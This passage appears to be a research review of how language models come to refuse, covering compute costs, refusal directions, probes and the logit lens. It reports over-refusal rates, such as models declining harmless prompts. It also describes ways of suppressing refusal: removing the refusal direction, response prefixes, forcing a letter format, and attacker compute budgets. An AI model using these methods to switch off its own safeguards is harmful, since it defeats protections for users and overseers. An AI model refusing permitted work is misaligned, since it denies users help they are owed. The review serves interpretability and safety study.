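# Whether refusing costs a language model more computation than complying, and how prompt format affects refusal

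## How does a language model decide whether to refuse?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to answer questions and follow instructions, but also to refuse some requests, such as for help with stealing an identity. Users and researchers keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Nobody has a complete account of why they work. One conjecture is that refusing takes more computation than complying, so anything that limits computation weakens refusal first. Another is that some jailbreaks get the model to start its response before the computation behind refusal can affect it. Both conjectures are about how a model turns a prompt into a response, so this section explains that process first.

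### How a model produces a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. At each position in the text, a layer takes in the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, computes an update, and adds it to the current position's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it carries what early layers compute about a request to later layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run of the network over the text so far is called a forward pass.

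Probabilities are all that a forward pass delivers. A separate piece of software picks one token, either the most probable or a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This is autoregressive generation, and it makes the probability of a whole response a product:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

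The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. No step deletes text, so if a model writes three sentences of help and then says it cannot help, the three sentences remain. Tokens are drawn at random from these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on another. Saying that a model refuses a prompt therefore means that it has a high probability of refusing.

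The network processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel before it generates the first token of the response. Information still flows only from left to right, so the vector at the tenth token cannot depend on the eleventh. If a request becomes harmful only in its last few words, the vectors at earlier positions cannot reflect that harm.

The prompt is one continuous string. Software uses fixed markers, in a format called the chat template, to separate the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages and the model's own turns. The string ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, and the next token is the first of the response. The model can distinguish the user's words from its own only by these markers. If someone adds a response prefix, meaning a few words after the last marker, the model continues from it as it would from words it had produced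 itself.

### How training produces refusals

Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text. They then train it further on conversations formatted with the chat template, and this stage includes safety training. *AlphaAlign* (2025) divides prompts into harmful and benign ones, and formally defines a well-aligned model as one that refuses every harmful prompt and helps with every benign one. To train a model to do this, developers either show it harmful requests followed by refusals and adjust its weights until refusals become the probable continuation, or let it answer, score the answers and reinforce the good ones.

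Both methods adjust the same weights that the model uses to write recipes and computer code. Neither adds a separate module that inspects the request and decides whether to refuse. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that developers do not program these models directly, that the models learn their own strategies during training, and that developers cannot simply read those strategies directly. A model may well contain something that works like an inspector, but it would have developed during training, and researchers would have to find it.

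Some of the better evidence that refusal is a learned continuation comes from models with little or no safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports refusals from models that had not yet gone through chat training. In its experiments, a vector taken from the activations of a chat-trained model could both induce and suppress refusal in the base version. In LLaMA 1 7B, however, chat training seemed to add new or different refusal mechanisms. That model's training text predates ChatGPT and so cannot contain ChatGPT's refusals. One possible explanation is that newer base models learned to refuse partly from chatbot transcripts on the web.

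A model can also learn to refuse by imitating another model. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied a small model trained on about 800,000 samples of output from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The small model's developers document no safety-specific training for it, but it still refuses some harmful requests. By contrast, OpenAI's safety training taught GPT-OSS-20B, also in the study, to recall written safety policies and reason over them before answering.

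A model trained on examples of refusal may not refuse every harmful request when the harmful aim is presented in a different way. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a reasoning model. Both responded safely every time when they only had to retrieve the harmful request from their context. When they had to piece the harmful aim together from fragments, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

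Developers can also add a guard model, a separate classifier with its own weights that screens prompts or responses for harmful content. A guard model can block a response that the main model has already written, whereas a check inside the main model can only change the probabilities of tokens it has yet to generate.

### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response that declines to give the help requested, but studies classify borderline cases differently. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructed its human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. The automated judge in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) counts a reply as compliance if it expresses concern but still provides the content, even in part. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) objects to yes-or-no scoring altogether, because it scores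 a refusal that leaks 30% of the harmful information the same as a complete one. Refusal rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

Models also differ considerably in how often and how they refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models complied fully or partly 21% of the time, ranging from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. Models gave ethical reasons in 70% of their refusals and no reason in 23%. Three older models accounted for many of the unexplained refusals; GPT-4o refused without a reason 92% of the time.

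Harmful compliance means giving real, on-topic help with a harmful request. A damaged model can fail to refuse and still produce only rambling, on-topic text that helps no one, so Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, discarded repetitive text before scoring. Even fluent jailbroken answers may be poor. *The Jailbreak Tax* trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, where answers can be checked, then applied eight jailbreaks and found that the answers were consistently less useful.

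The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request. How common it is depends heavily on the test. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a standard set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and 21.9% of the benign prompts in WildJailbreak. To avoid counting over-refusal as safety, Azizi and colleagues report the refusal gap, which is the share of harmful prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses every prompt or complies with every prompt scores zero.

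### Probes, refusal directions and interventions

Anyone with access to a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers in the residual stream, while it processes a prompt. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers to test what information they contain. Azizi and colleagues, for example, trained a probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and tested it on prompts it had not been trained on, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe can often identify a prompt's topic or language too, whether or not either affects refusal.

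A refusal direction is a candidate for the thing that does have influence. To find one, researchers average the activations over prompts that the model refused, subtract the average over prompts that it complied with, and keep the resulting vector, u. They can then intervene, which means changing the activations while the model runs. To remove the direction from an activation h, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

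h′ = h − (h · û) û, where û is u scaled to length 1.

Researchers strengthen the direction by adding a multiple of u. If removing the direction stops refusals or adding it produces them, with the prompt and weights unchanged, the direction helps cause refusal in that model. A probe cannot show this because it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

Azizi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from two models. The refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 95% to 89% in the larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Averaging produces a direction for both models, and only removing it shows that refusal depends mostly on that direction in the first model and very little on it in the second. In the experiments that added the direction, the researchers also tried a random vector of the same length, to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same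 effect.

Interventions can also mislead. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed refusal directions from reasoning models, scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% in relative terms, so the operation affected more than refusal. The refusal direction also may not be unique. Removing a single direction suppresses refusal in many chat models, but *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes evidence that refusal occupies more than one dimension.

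### One request, from prompt to refusal

Suppose a user asks a chat model for help with identity fraud. Before the model runs, software wraps the request in the chat template, adds the system message and may send the whole prompt to a guard model. The guard model may block the request, a different system message may make refusal more or less likely, and a response prefix may set the reply's opening words.

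The model then processes the prompt, and as the vectors pass through its layers, they come to carry the information that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues, whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, extracted a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and a direction for refusal at the template tokens that follow. Their interventions showed that the two work separately. A model can therefore fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still doesn't refuse. Li and Harris saw the second failure in models that skip layers to save computation. Harmful intent was already detectable in the earlier layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the response was safe.

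Then the software picks the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this token is a strong sign of whether the model will refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that, on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, "I" opens the large majority of the model's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers, which tend to begin with "The" or "To". If "I" and a compliant opening have similar probabilities, a random draw decides between them.

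Yamaguchi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they locate a non-reasoning model's whole decision at this boundary between prompt and response. Every later token needs a new forward pass, and a refusal could begin at any of these passes. But models with ordinary safety training seldom start refusing once the opening words of the response point towards help.

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before the response that the user sees. The decision to refuse or comply could form at the start of the trace, partway through it, or at the switch to the final response. To test whether the trace affects the outcome, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five responses from each trace. In all four models they tested, responses from the same trace agreed with one another more than responses to the same prompt did, so the prompt alone did not always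 determine the outcome.

Last, a guard model may screen the finished response and withhold it.

### The cost hypothesis and the ordering hypothesis

The cost hypothesis is the conjecture that refusing takes more internal computation than complying, so that limiting computation weakens refusal first. A forward pass in an ordinary model takes the same amount of arithmetic whatever the text is about, so the extra computation would have to take another form, such as more layers before refusal becomes the probable outcome or longer reasoning before the model refuses. Experiments can test the hypothesis by reducing computation equally for all prompts, which should shrink the refusal gap faster than it lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks. If a model loses its ability to do arithmetic before it stops refusing, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

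In his preprint *The Invariant Energetic Cost of Constraint Persistence*, Abreu Filho (2026) proposes that robustly aligned models show "computational friction", a measurable increase in the processing required when a prompt turns harmful, together with low uncertainty about the next token. To isolate the part due to safety, he would measure the friction before and after removing the model's refusal direction and take the difference. That difference should be larger for a harmful request than for a harmless one of similar length and vocabulary.

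The preprint reports no experiments, and its claim is narrower than the cost hypothesis. Abreu Filho allows for low-friction refusals, which he considers reflexive and brittle, so he treats high friction as a mark of good refusals rather than of refusals in general. He concedes that arithmetic per token is typically constant in ordinary models. The substitute measures he proposes include response time, which varies with the hardware, and the size of the activations, which is not a measure of computation in any plain sense. The cost hypothesis is best treated as a conjecture that no one has yet seriously defended. It also differs from the "safety tax" described in *Safety Tax* (2025), which is the reasoning ability that a model loses through safety training.

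The ordering hypothesis holds that some jailbreaks work because the model commits to a response before the computation that would trigger refusal, or at a point where that computation can't affect the response. To test this, researchers can keep the request the same and change only how the response has to begin. If the hypothesis is right, the model should refuse less often while a probe still classifies the request as harmful. If the probe fails too, the change has stopped the model from detecting the harm, which is a different explanation.

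*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* makes a related but stronger claim, that models filter for safety at a sequence of distinct checkpoints and that a jailbreak's success depends on which checkpoint it targets. The ordering hypothesis requires only that a response can begin before the refusal. Adding a response prefix removes no layers from the model, and removing layers does not change the order of events, so experiments can test either hypothesis while holding the other's variable fixed.

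## Does a refusal take more computation than an answer?

A refusal and an answer take the same amount of computation per token in a dense transformer, the ordinary design in which every token passes through every layer. Whichever response has more tokens therefore takes more computation overall.

### Counting the operations

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is multiplying a number by one of the model's weights and adding the product to a running total. That is two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per weight, so a dense model with N parameters performs about 2N FLOPs for every token it reads or writes. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, uses this estimate to calculate how much computation a response takes, and notes that the estimate is necessarily the same per token for models of the same size.

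An 8-billion-parameter model therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token. Suppose it receives a harmful request in a prompt of 500 tokens:

| Response | Tokens read and written | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 40-token refusal | 540 | 8.6 trillion |
| 800-token answer | 1,300 | 20.8 trillion |
| 1,000 tokens of reasoning, then the refusal | 1,540 | 24.6 trillion |
| 1,000 tokens of reasoning, then the answer | 2,300 | 36.8 trillion |

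Reading the prompt takes 8 trillion operations, which is nearly all the computation for the short refusal. The answer takes 2.4 times as much computation as that refusal. A refusal that follows a 1,000-token reasoning trace takes more computation than an answer given without reasoning. If the model reasons before both responses, the refusal takes more only if its trace is over 760 tokens longer than the answer's. Even without reasoning, a refusal can take more computation when the user asks for a one-word answer, because the refusal is longer.

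The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which each position draws on all the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, it adds about 4% to the computation for the 1,300th token, so long responses take slightly more computation than the table shows. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* also leaves out the limits that memory places on speed. Running time can be far from proportional to the number of operations, because the model processes a prompt in parallel but generates its response one token at a time. The 800-token answer takes 20 times as many generation steps as the 40-token refusal, but 2.4 times as much arithmetic.

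### How long refusals and answers are

Forty tokens is a realistic length for a refusal, though the range is wide. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured refusals of requests for hateful text about demographic groups. Llama-70B's refusals averaged 13 to 16 tokens, depending on whether the prompts varied the target's gender, nationality or religion. Gemini 1.5 Pro's averaged 105 to 123. GPT-4o's averaged 20 tokens when the prompts varied nationality but 111 when they varied gender. In a comparison limited to prompts that a model refused for every group, refusals were significantly longer when the target was men than when it was other groups. The length of a refusal evidently depends on more than whether the model judged the request harmful.

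All of those models date from 2024, and newer ones tend to write more when they refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, three older models mostly refused without giving a reason, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Across the paper's 16 models, 55% of refusals offered some other help or a change of topic, and 39% actually provided a safer alternative, such as steps for securing one's own account instead of breaking into someone else's. These percentages don't measure length in tokens, but a refusal that includes a set of instructions can easily be as long as an answer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models apologise less, but this shortens a refusal by only a few words. Their early 2024 models apologised in more than 90% of refusals, compared with at most 4% for their early 2026 models.

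Ordinary answers can differ in length by even more than the twentyfold gap between the refusal and the answer in the worked example. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* compared small models that answer questions about images. Qwen3.5-4B wrote 1,284 tokens per response, about 40 times as many as DatologyAI's models, which wrote about 30. DatologyAI's 4-billion-parameter model still came within about one percentage point of Qwen's accuracy. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells the kind of data curation that it credits for the short answers.

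Reasoning models have widened the spread. According to figures the paper cites from the research organisation Epoch AI, reasoning models write about eight times as many tokens as other models, and their average output grows about fivefold a year. The paper also reports that turning OpenAI's reasoning-effort setting from medium to high increases output by a factor of 1.6. In the worked example, lengthening the trace from 1,000 to 1,600 tokens would add 9.6 trillion operations, more than an entire refusal without a trace requires. For a reasoning model, then, the length of the trace can affect total computation far more than whether the response is a refusal.

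### Models that spend different amounts on different tokens

A mixture-of-experts model doesn't use every weight on every token. A layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The formula then counts only the active parameters, those the token passes through. A model with 20 billion parameters that activates 4 billion per token performs about 8 billion operations per token, half as many as the dense model in the worked example. Refusals and answers may well pass through different experts, but they take the same amount of computation per token if the router always picks the same number of experts and the experts are equally large, as is usual.

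In models that use early exit or layer skipping, the amount of computation can vary from token to token. An early-exit model stops partway through its layers when a rule predicts that the rest will add little, while a layer-skipping model, like those Li and Harris studied, leaves out selected layers. A token that passes through 16 of 32 layers takes roughly half as much computation as one that passes through all 32. A refusal could therefore take more operations per token than an answer in such a model.

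Looped models, which run the same block of weights several times, allow this too. One loop of a four-loop Ouro model takes a quarter of the full computation. The Ouro models can stop early, using a small component that predicts when further loops will not help. Azizi and colleagues found that this mechanism uses almost the same number of loops on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. This is some evidence against the idea that harmful requests need more computation, although the study compared types of prompt rather than refusals and compliant responses. The component also predicts whether more loops would improve the output in general, so it could easily miss a benefit specific to safety.

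The software that runs a dense model can also introduce differences. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps those it accepts. Any work on rejected tokens is wasted. Stock phrases are easy to predict, so a formulaic refusal probably wastes less work than a detailed answer.

### Refusing before any text is written

A system can refuse without generating any tokens if it reads the decision from the model's activations. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation this takes in systems that turn plain-language questions into database queries. The method refuses questions that the database can't answer, such as those that refer to a column that doesn't exist. It does not deal with harmful requests.

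The researchers left the language model unchanged and trained a probe with 19 million parameters on the activations from one of its middle layers. The probe estimates the probability that a question is answerable, and the system refuses if the estimate falls below a threshold. With Qwen-3-8B, deciding whether to refuse took 54 milliseconds, including about 2 for the probe. A rival method has the model generate ten outputs and measures how much they agree. It took 520 milliseconds according to the figures in the paper's latency table, although the text gives 740.

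By the formula, running a 19-million-parameter probe over a 500-token prompt takes about 19 billion operations, slightly more than an 8-billion-parameter model needs for one token. In the worked example, a refusal made with the probe would take about 8.0 trillion operations, compared with 8.6 trillion for the 40-token refusal. The difference is small because reading the prompt accounts for most of both totals. It would be much larger if the probe replaced a refusal that came after a long reasoning trace.

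The probe took little computation to run, but its accuracy on TriageSQL, one of the paper's four benchmarks, was 85%. A simple linear probe took even less, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed refusals and false ones, was 70.4%, compared with 87.1% for the full probe. The full probe also needs new training data for each setting, though about 300 examples are enough.

These accuracy figures give little evidence of how well a probe would detect harmful requests, because detecting a missing column and detecting a harmful purpose are different problems. The computation figures should apply much better, since a probe of a given size performs the same arithmetic whatever it has learned to detect. They show that a system can add a refusal decision with very little computation, but they don't measure how much of a chat model's computation goes into the refusals it learned in training.

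### What an attacker pays

In jailbreak research, "cost" also refers to the computation an attacker uses to get a model to comply. This is separate from the computation the model uses to refuse. A model that refuses in 13 tokens might take a lot of computation to jailbreak, while one that writes a 600-token explanation might comply with the next prompt.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs against ten models from three families. It ran three kinds of automated attack, which differ greatly in how much computation they use, and plotted the risk of a successful attack against the running total of operations. The usual measure, success within a fixed number of attempts, counts every attempt equally regardless of how much computation it uses.

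More training did not always increase the computation needed to break a model. Tulu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of its training, was most resistant after the stage in which it learned from example responses, and less resistant after the two later stages. In a separate comparison of Qwen3-4B before and after additional safety training, the abstract concludes that the training raised the computation an attacker needs overall but left some categories of harm disproportionately accessible. However, the safety-trained version was easier to break with the most computation-heavy kind of attack. Within a single model, the computation an attacker needed differed by up to about five times between categories of harm.

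Larger models gave better protection against attacks that need a lot of computation than against those that need little. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, the computation needed to reach a 50% risk rose 20-fold for the most computationally demanding kind of attack and only 2.8-fold for the least demanding. Some of the 20-fold rise follows from the 2N formula, because the larger model has roughly 15 times as many parameters and so needs roughly 15 times as much computation per token. The larger model was also somewhat harder to attack. Within a fixed number of attempts, the success rate of the most demanding attack fell from 99% to 73%, while that of the least demanding fell only from 99% to 94%. Attackers can also reduce the computation they need by preparing an attack on a small model and reusing it on another, but this succeeded only 15% of the time in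 the study's test.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of classification tasks, also found that larger models are not consistently more robust unless they have had explicit safety training. On a spam-detection task, when defenders doubled the computation they used to train against attacks, attackers needed less than twice as much as before to keep the same success rate. This was true at every model size tested. Spam detection is very different from refusing a request, so the exact ratio may not hold for chat models.

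The effort an attacker needs to get past a model's refusals is no evidence that refusing takes more computation than answering. If an attacker needs a hundred attempts where ten used to be enough, the model may have refused ninety more times, with each refusal as short as before and taking no more computation.

### Where refusal could still need more computation

The cost hypothesis concerns the computation a model does before it starts to refuse. In a dense model without a reasoning trace, this cannot take more operations than arriving at an answer, because the architecture fixes the number of operations for a prompt of a given length.

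Whether refusals take more computation in total is an empirical question. A terse refusal takes less than a long answer, but a refusal can take more if the model reasons at length or writes out a safer alternative. Total computation is a poor guide to what happens when computation is limited, however. A limit of 100 tokens per response would cut off the 800-token answer and leave the 40-token refusal intact, the opposite of what the cost hypothesis predicts.

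Only measurements can show whether reasoning models need longer traces to refuse than to comply, and whether refusal depends on later layers than compliance does. If it does, a dense model would still perform the same number of operations in both cases, but removing those later layers would weaken refusal before compliance.

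## At which layer of the network does refusal take shape?

Every token passes through all the layers of a dense model, but refusal could depend on more of those layers than compliance does. In a 32-layer model, for example, the vector at the end of the prompt might point towards compliance through the first 20 layers, with later layers turning it towards refusal only if the prompt is harmful.

Most of the evidence is observational. Researchers record activations and look for the layer where those activations begin to predict a refusal, or the layer where refusing words become the most likely continuation. These methods detect different events, and their results for a single model range from about a third of the way through the network to nearly the end.

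### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For each layer l and each of those positions i, they computed a difference in means:

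r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

Here μ is the mean activation over the harmful instructions and ν is the mean over the harmless ones. A model with 32 layers and five such template tokens has 160 candidate vectors. The researchers tested them on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept the one that best met three criteria: removing it suppressed refusal, adding it induced refusal, and it otherwise changed the model's behaviour very little.

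They then tested the chosen vector on new prompts. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed its direction at every layer and position, refusal rates fell and the models produced unsafe responses. When they added the vector at a single layer, the models refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

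These tests showed that one vector can largely switch refusal on or off, but not where in the network refusal forms. The researchers removed the vector from all layers at once. They added it at only one layer, but they chose that layer because the vector worked well there, and refusal may normally form at a different one. Removing the vector also suppressed refusal less in some models. With its default system message, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with only 4.4% of the harmful requests in a second test set after the removal, compared with 62.9% without that message.

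### Several directions, and what they carry

Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful content, of questions too incomplete to answer, and of requests that treat the model as a human being. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0.

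Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more harmful and harmless prompts. Removing them had more varied effects. After the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models rarely refused harmful prompts but still refused roughly 30 to 50% of prompts in categories unrelated to safety. One explanation comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that break each activation down into a few active features. The different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and each also had some of its own that mostly affected how the model phrased the refusal.

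A refusal direction may therefore carry information about wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested this by taking the direction for harmful prompts in Gemma-2-9B and adding it while the model processed questions about its own instructions, which it already refused to answer. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of safety vocabulary, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 terms per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size produced between about 1 and 2 terms per 100 tokens.

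The refusal direction partly reflects the style and vocabulary of a refusal. A difference in means can also pick up any other systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, including topic and phrasing. A layer where the refusal direction stands out could be one that prepares the wording of a refusal that is already likely.

Khindkar and Povarova also compared layers 9, 20 and 31 of the model's 42 by switching off 250 features that were more active on harmful prompts. An automated judge scored compliance from 0 to 5. The average score on harmful requests rose by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. The wording of the responses also changed at layer 31, from statements that the model could not help to warnings that the request was dangerous.

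Refusal of harmful requests in this model seems to rely on features that become important somewhere between layers 9 and 20 and still matter late in the network. By contrast, switching off the features for refusing questions about the model's instructions had a modest effect at layer 9 (0.35) and a slightly smaller one at the two later layers. The tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. They also covered only three layers, so they show only roughly where refusal takes shape.

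### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, and their models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones. Their vector could therefore represent the harmfulness of the prompt, the coming refusal, or both. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful prompts that a model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused.

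The study used chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each layer, it averaged the activations for refused harmful prompts and for accepted harmless prompts, then checked which average was closer to the activations for accepted harmful prompts and refused harmless prompts. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful prompts mostly resembled refused harmful ones. At the last template token, just before the response, they resembled accepted harmless prompts instead. Refused harmless prompts shifted the other way, from resembling accepted harmless prompts to resembling refused harmful ones. These results support the view that the models encode harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the template tokens.

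An intervention supported this reading. The researchers added a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Here "No" meant that the prompt was harmless, although the word is also typical of refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless prompt changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. The refusal direction made the model more likely to use the language of refusal without changing its assessment of the prompt.

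In Llama 3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction was most effective at layer 9, where it made the model refuse 94% of harmless prompts. Adding the refusal direction was most effective at layer 11, where it made the model refuse all of them. Each layer draws on the vectors at earlier positions, so information about harm that is present at the end of the instruction by layer 9 can reach the template tokens one or two layers later. The results are consistent with that sequence but are weak evidence for it, because the layer where an intervention works best may not be the layer where the model normally computes harmfulness or refusal.

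Strong refusal signals appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 needs more layers to reach a refusal because it is less capable. If they are right, the number of layers needed to refuse a harmful prompt varies by model, and newer models may need fewer. But a comparison of three models can't establish that capability explains the difference, since the models also differ in their training data.

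*EmoRSS* (2026), a paper on how emotional language leads models to refuse harmless requests, reports how well probes at each layer could predict whether a model would refuse or comply. Through the early and middle layers, probes at the end of the user's turn did about as well as probes at the last token before the response. From layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, probes at the last token predicted better at every layer, and their lead grew with depth. This fits the idea that refusal forms at the template tokens from about the middle of the network onwards.

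Information about the type of harm is available much earlier. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the last prompt token to distinguish ten categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. It scored 0.90 at the first of the model's 28 layers and 0.94 at the best, layer 22, where chance is 0.5. Every prompt in the test was harmful, so the probe was not tested on telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Individual words such as "gun" probably account for much of the score at the first layer.

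### Reading words from the middle layers

Probes need training on examples of refusal and compliance. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs none. It takes the vector from a middle layer and converts it into token probabilities as if it had come from the last layer:

P(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

The vector h(l) is the activation after layer l, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer. The matrix W gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into the probabilities P(l). Computing P(l) at every layer shows at which layer a particular word becomes the most probable next token.

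Howard and colleagues applied the lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". At block 18, "sorry" was not the top-ranked token in any of them. It first reached the top rank at block 22, in 14 of the 17, and had reached it in all 17 by block 23. The word that starts the refusal proper, such as "cannot", ranked first in 10 of the 17 at block 22. On its face, this suggests that refusal takes shape about four-fifths of the way through the network.

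The researchers warn against that conclusion. The lens locates the point where particular words become the leading prediction, and they state that it does not identify a causal decision point. Their data support the warning. "Sorry" is the third token of the response, so the model had already produced "I'm" before reaching it. And in all seven models, before any response was generated, a probe at the last token of the prompt could predict with near-perfect accuracy (0.992 to 0.996) whether the most probable response would be a refusal. The late rise of "sorry" also may not be specific to refusal, because the experiment did not follow the opening words of compliant answers, which might emerge just as late.

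Reasoning models are an even clearer example of top-ranked words failing to predict whether a model refuses. *First Token Matters* (2026) applied the logit lens to the start of reasoning traces written in response to harmful prompts. In the deep layers, words such as "Okay" rose towards the top of the ranking and typical refusal words fell, whether the model went on to refuse or to comply. "Okay" had a probability of 0.64 at layer 31 and 0.55 at layer 32. These models begin their reasoning this way, so treating the lens as a record of the decision would suggest that the model had decided to comply even when it went on to refuse.

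The same caution applies to refusal directions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines questions that Qwen3-1.7B declines because it doesn't know the answer rather than for safety reasons. When the researchers converted a refusal direction from layer 28 into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", a common opening for these refusals. They interpret the direction as a late commitment to an opening word.

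A raw logit lens has a further weakness. Middle layers may represent a word differently from the last layer, so a low rank can mean that the lens reads the vector badly. The tuned lens addresses this by training a small correction for each layer, so that its predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible:

P(l) = softmax(W · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

The matrix A(l) and the vector b(l) are the trained correction. This correction has its own drawback because, like a probe, it might detect information that later layers have yet to use.

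*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* applied the tuned lens to questions about hazardous knowledge in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. In the multiple-choice format, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, and between layers 22 and 25 of Qwen3-8B. In the open-ended format, the probability of the refusal's first token rose gradually from around layer 11, and it rose more for questions the model usually refused than for questions it never refused.

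In both models, the refusal token's probability therefore began to rise before the letter's, but it rose more slowly. Averaging could partly explain the slow rise. If the refusal token's probability jumped at layer 12 on one question and layer 25 on another, the average over many questions would still look gradual. The letter's probability is also an average, but it rose sharply, so the letter at least settles at a more consistent depth.

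### Why the measurements disagree

In *The Geometry of Refusal*, Ratnakar and Vats (2026) measured how far a model's internal states on harmful prompts diverge from its states on safe ones as depth increases. In Llama-3.1, the divergence stayed near zero for 95% of the network's depth and then jumped. In Qwen-2.5, it rose sharply about 40% of the way through. They describe Llama's pattern as a late decision and Qwen's as an early divergence. They suggest that both architecture and training contribute to the difference, but leave the cause to future work.

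Set beside the other results, the label "late decision" is hard to defend:

| Model | Event | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Adding the refusal direction works best (Zhao and colleagues) | Layer 11 of 32 (34%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The refusal token starts to rise (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*) | About layer 11 of 32 (34%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The last prompt token becomes the better predictor of refusal (*EmoRSS*) | Layer 15 of 32 (47%) |
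| Llama-3.1 | States on harmful and safe prompts diverge (Ratnakar and Vats) | About 95% |
| Qwen-2.5 | States on harmful and safe prompts diverge (Ratnakar and Vats) | About 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Sorry" becomes the top-ranked token (Howard and colleagues) | Blocks 22–23 of 28 (79–82%) |

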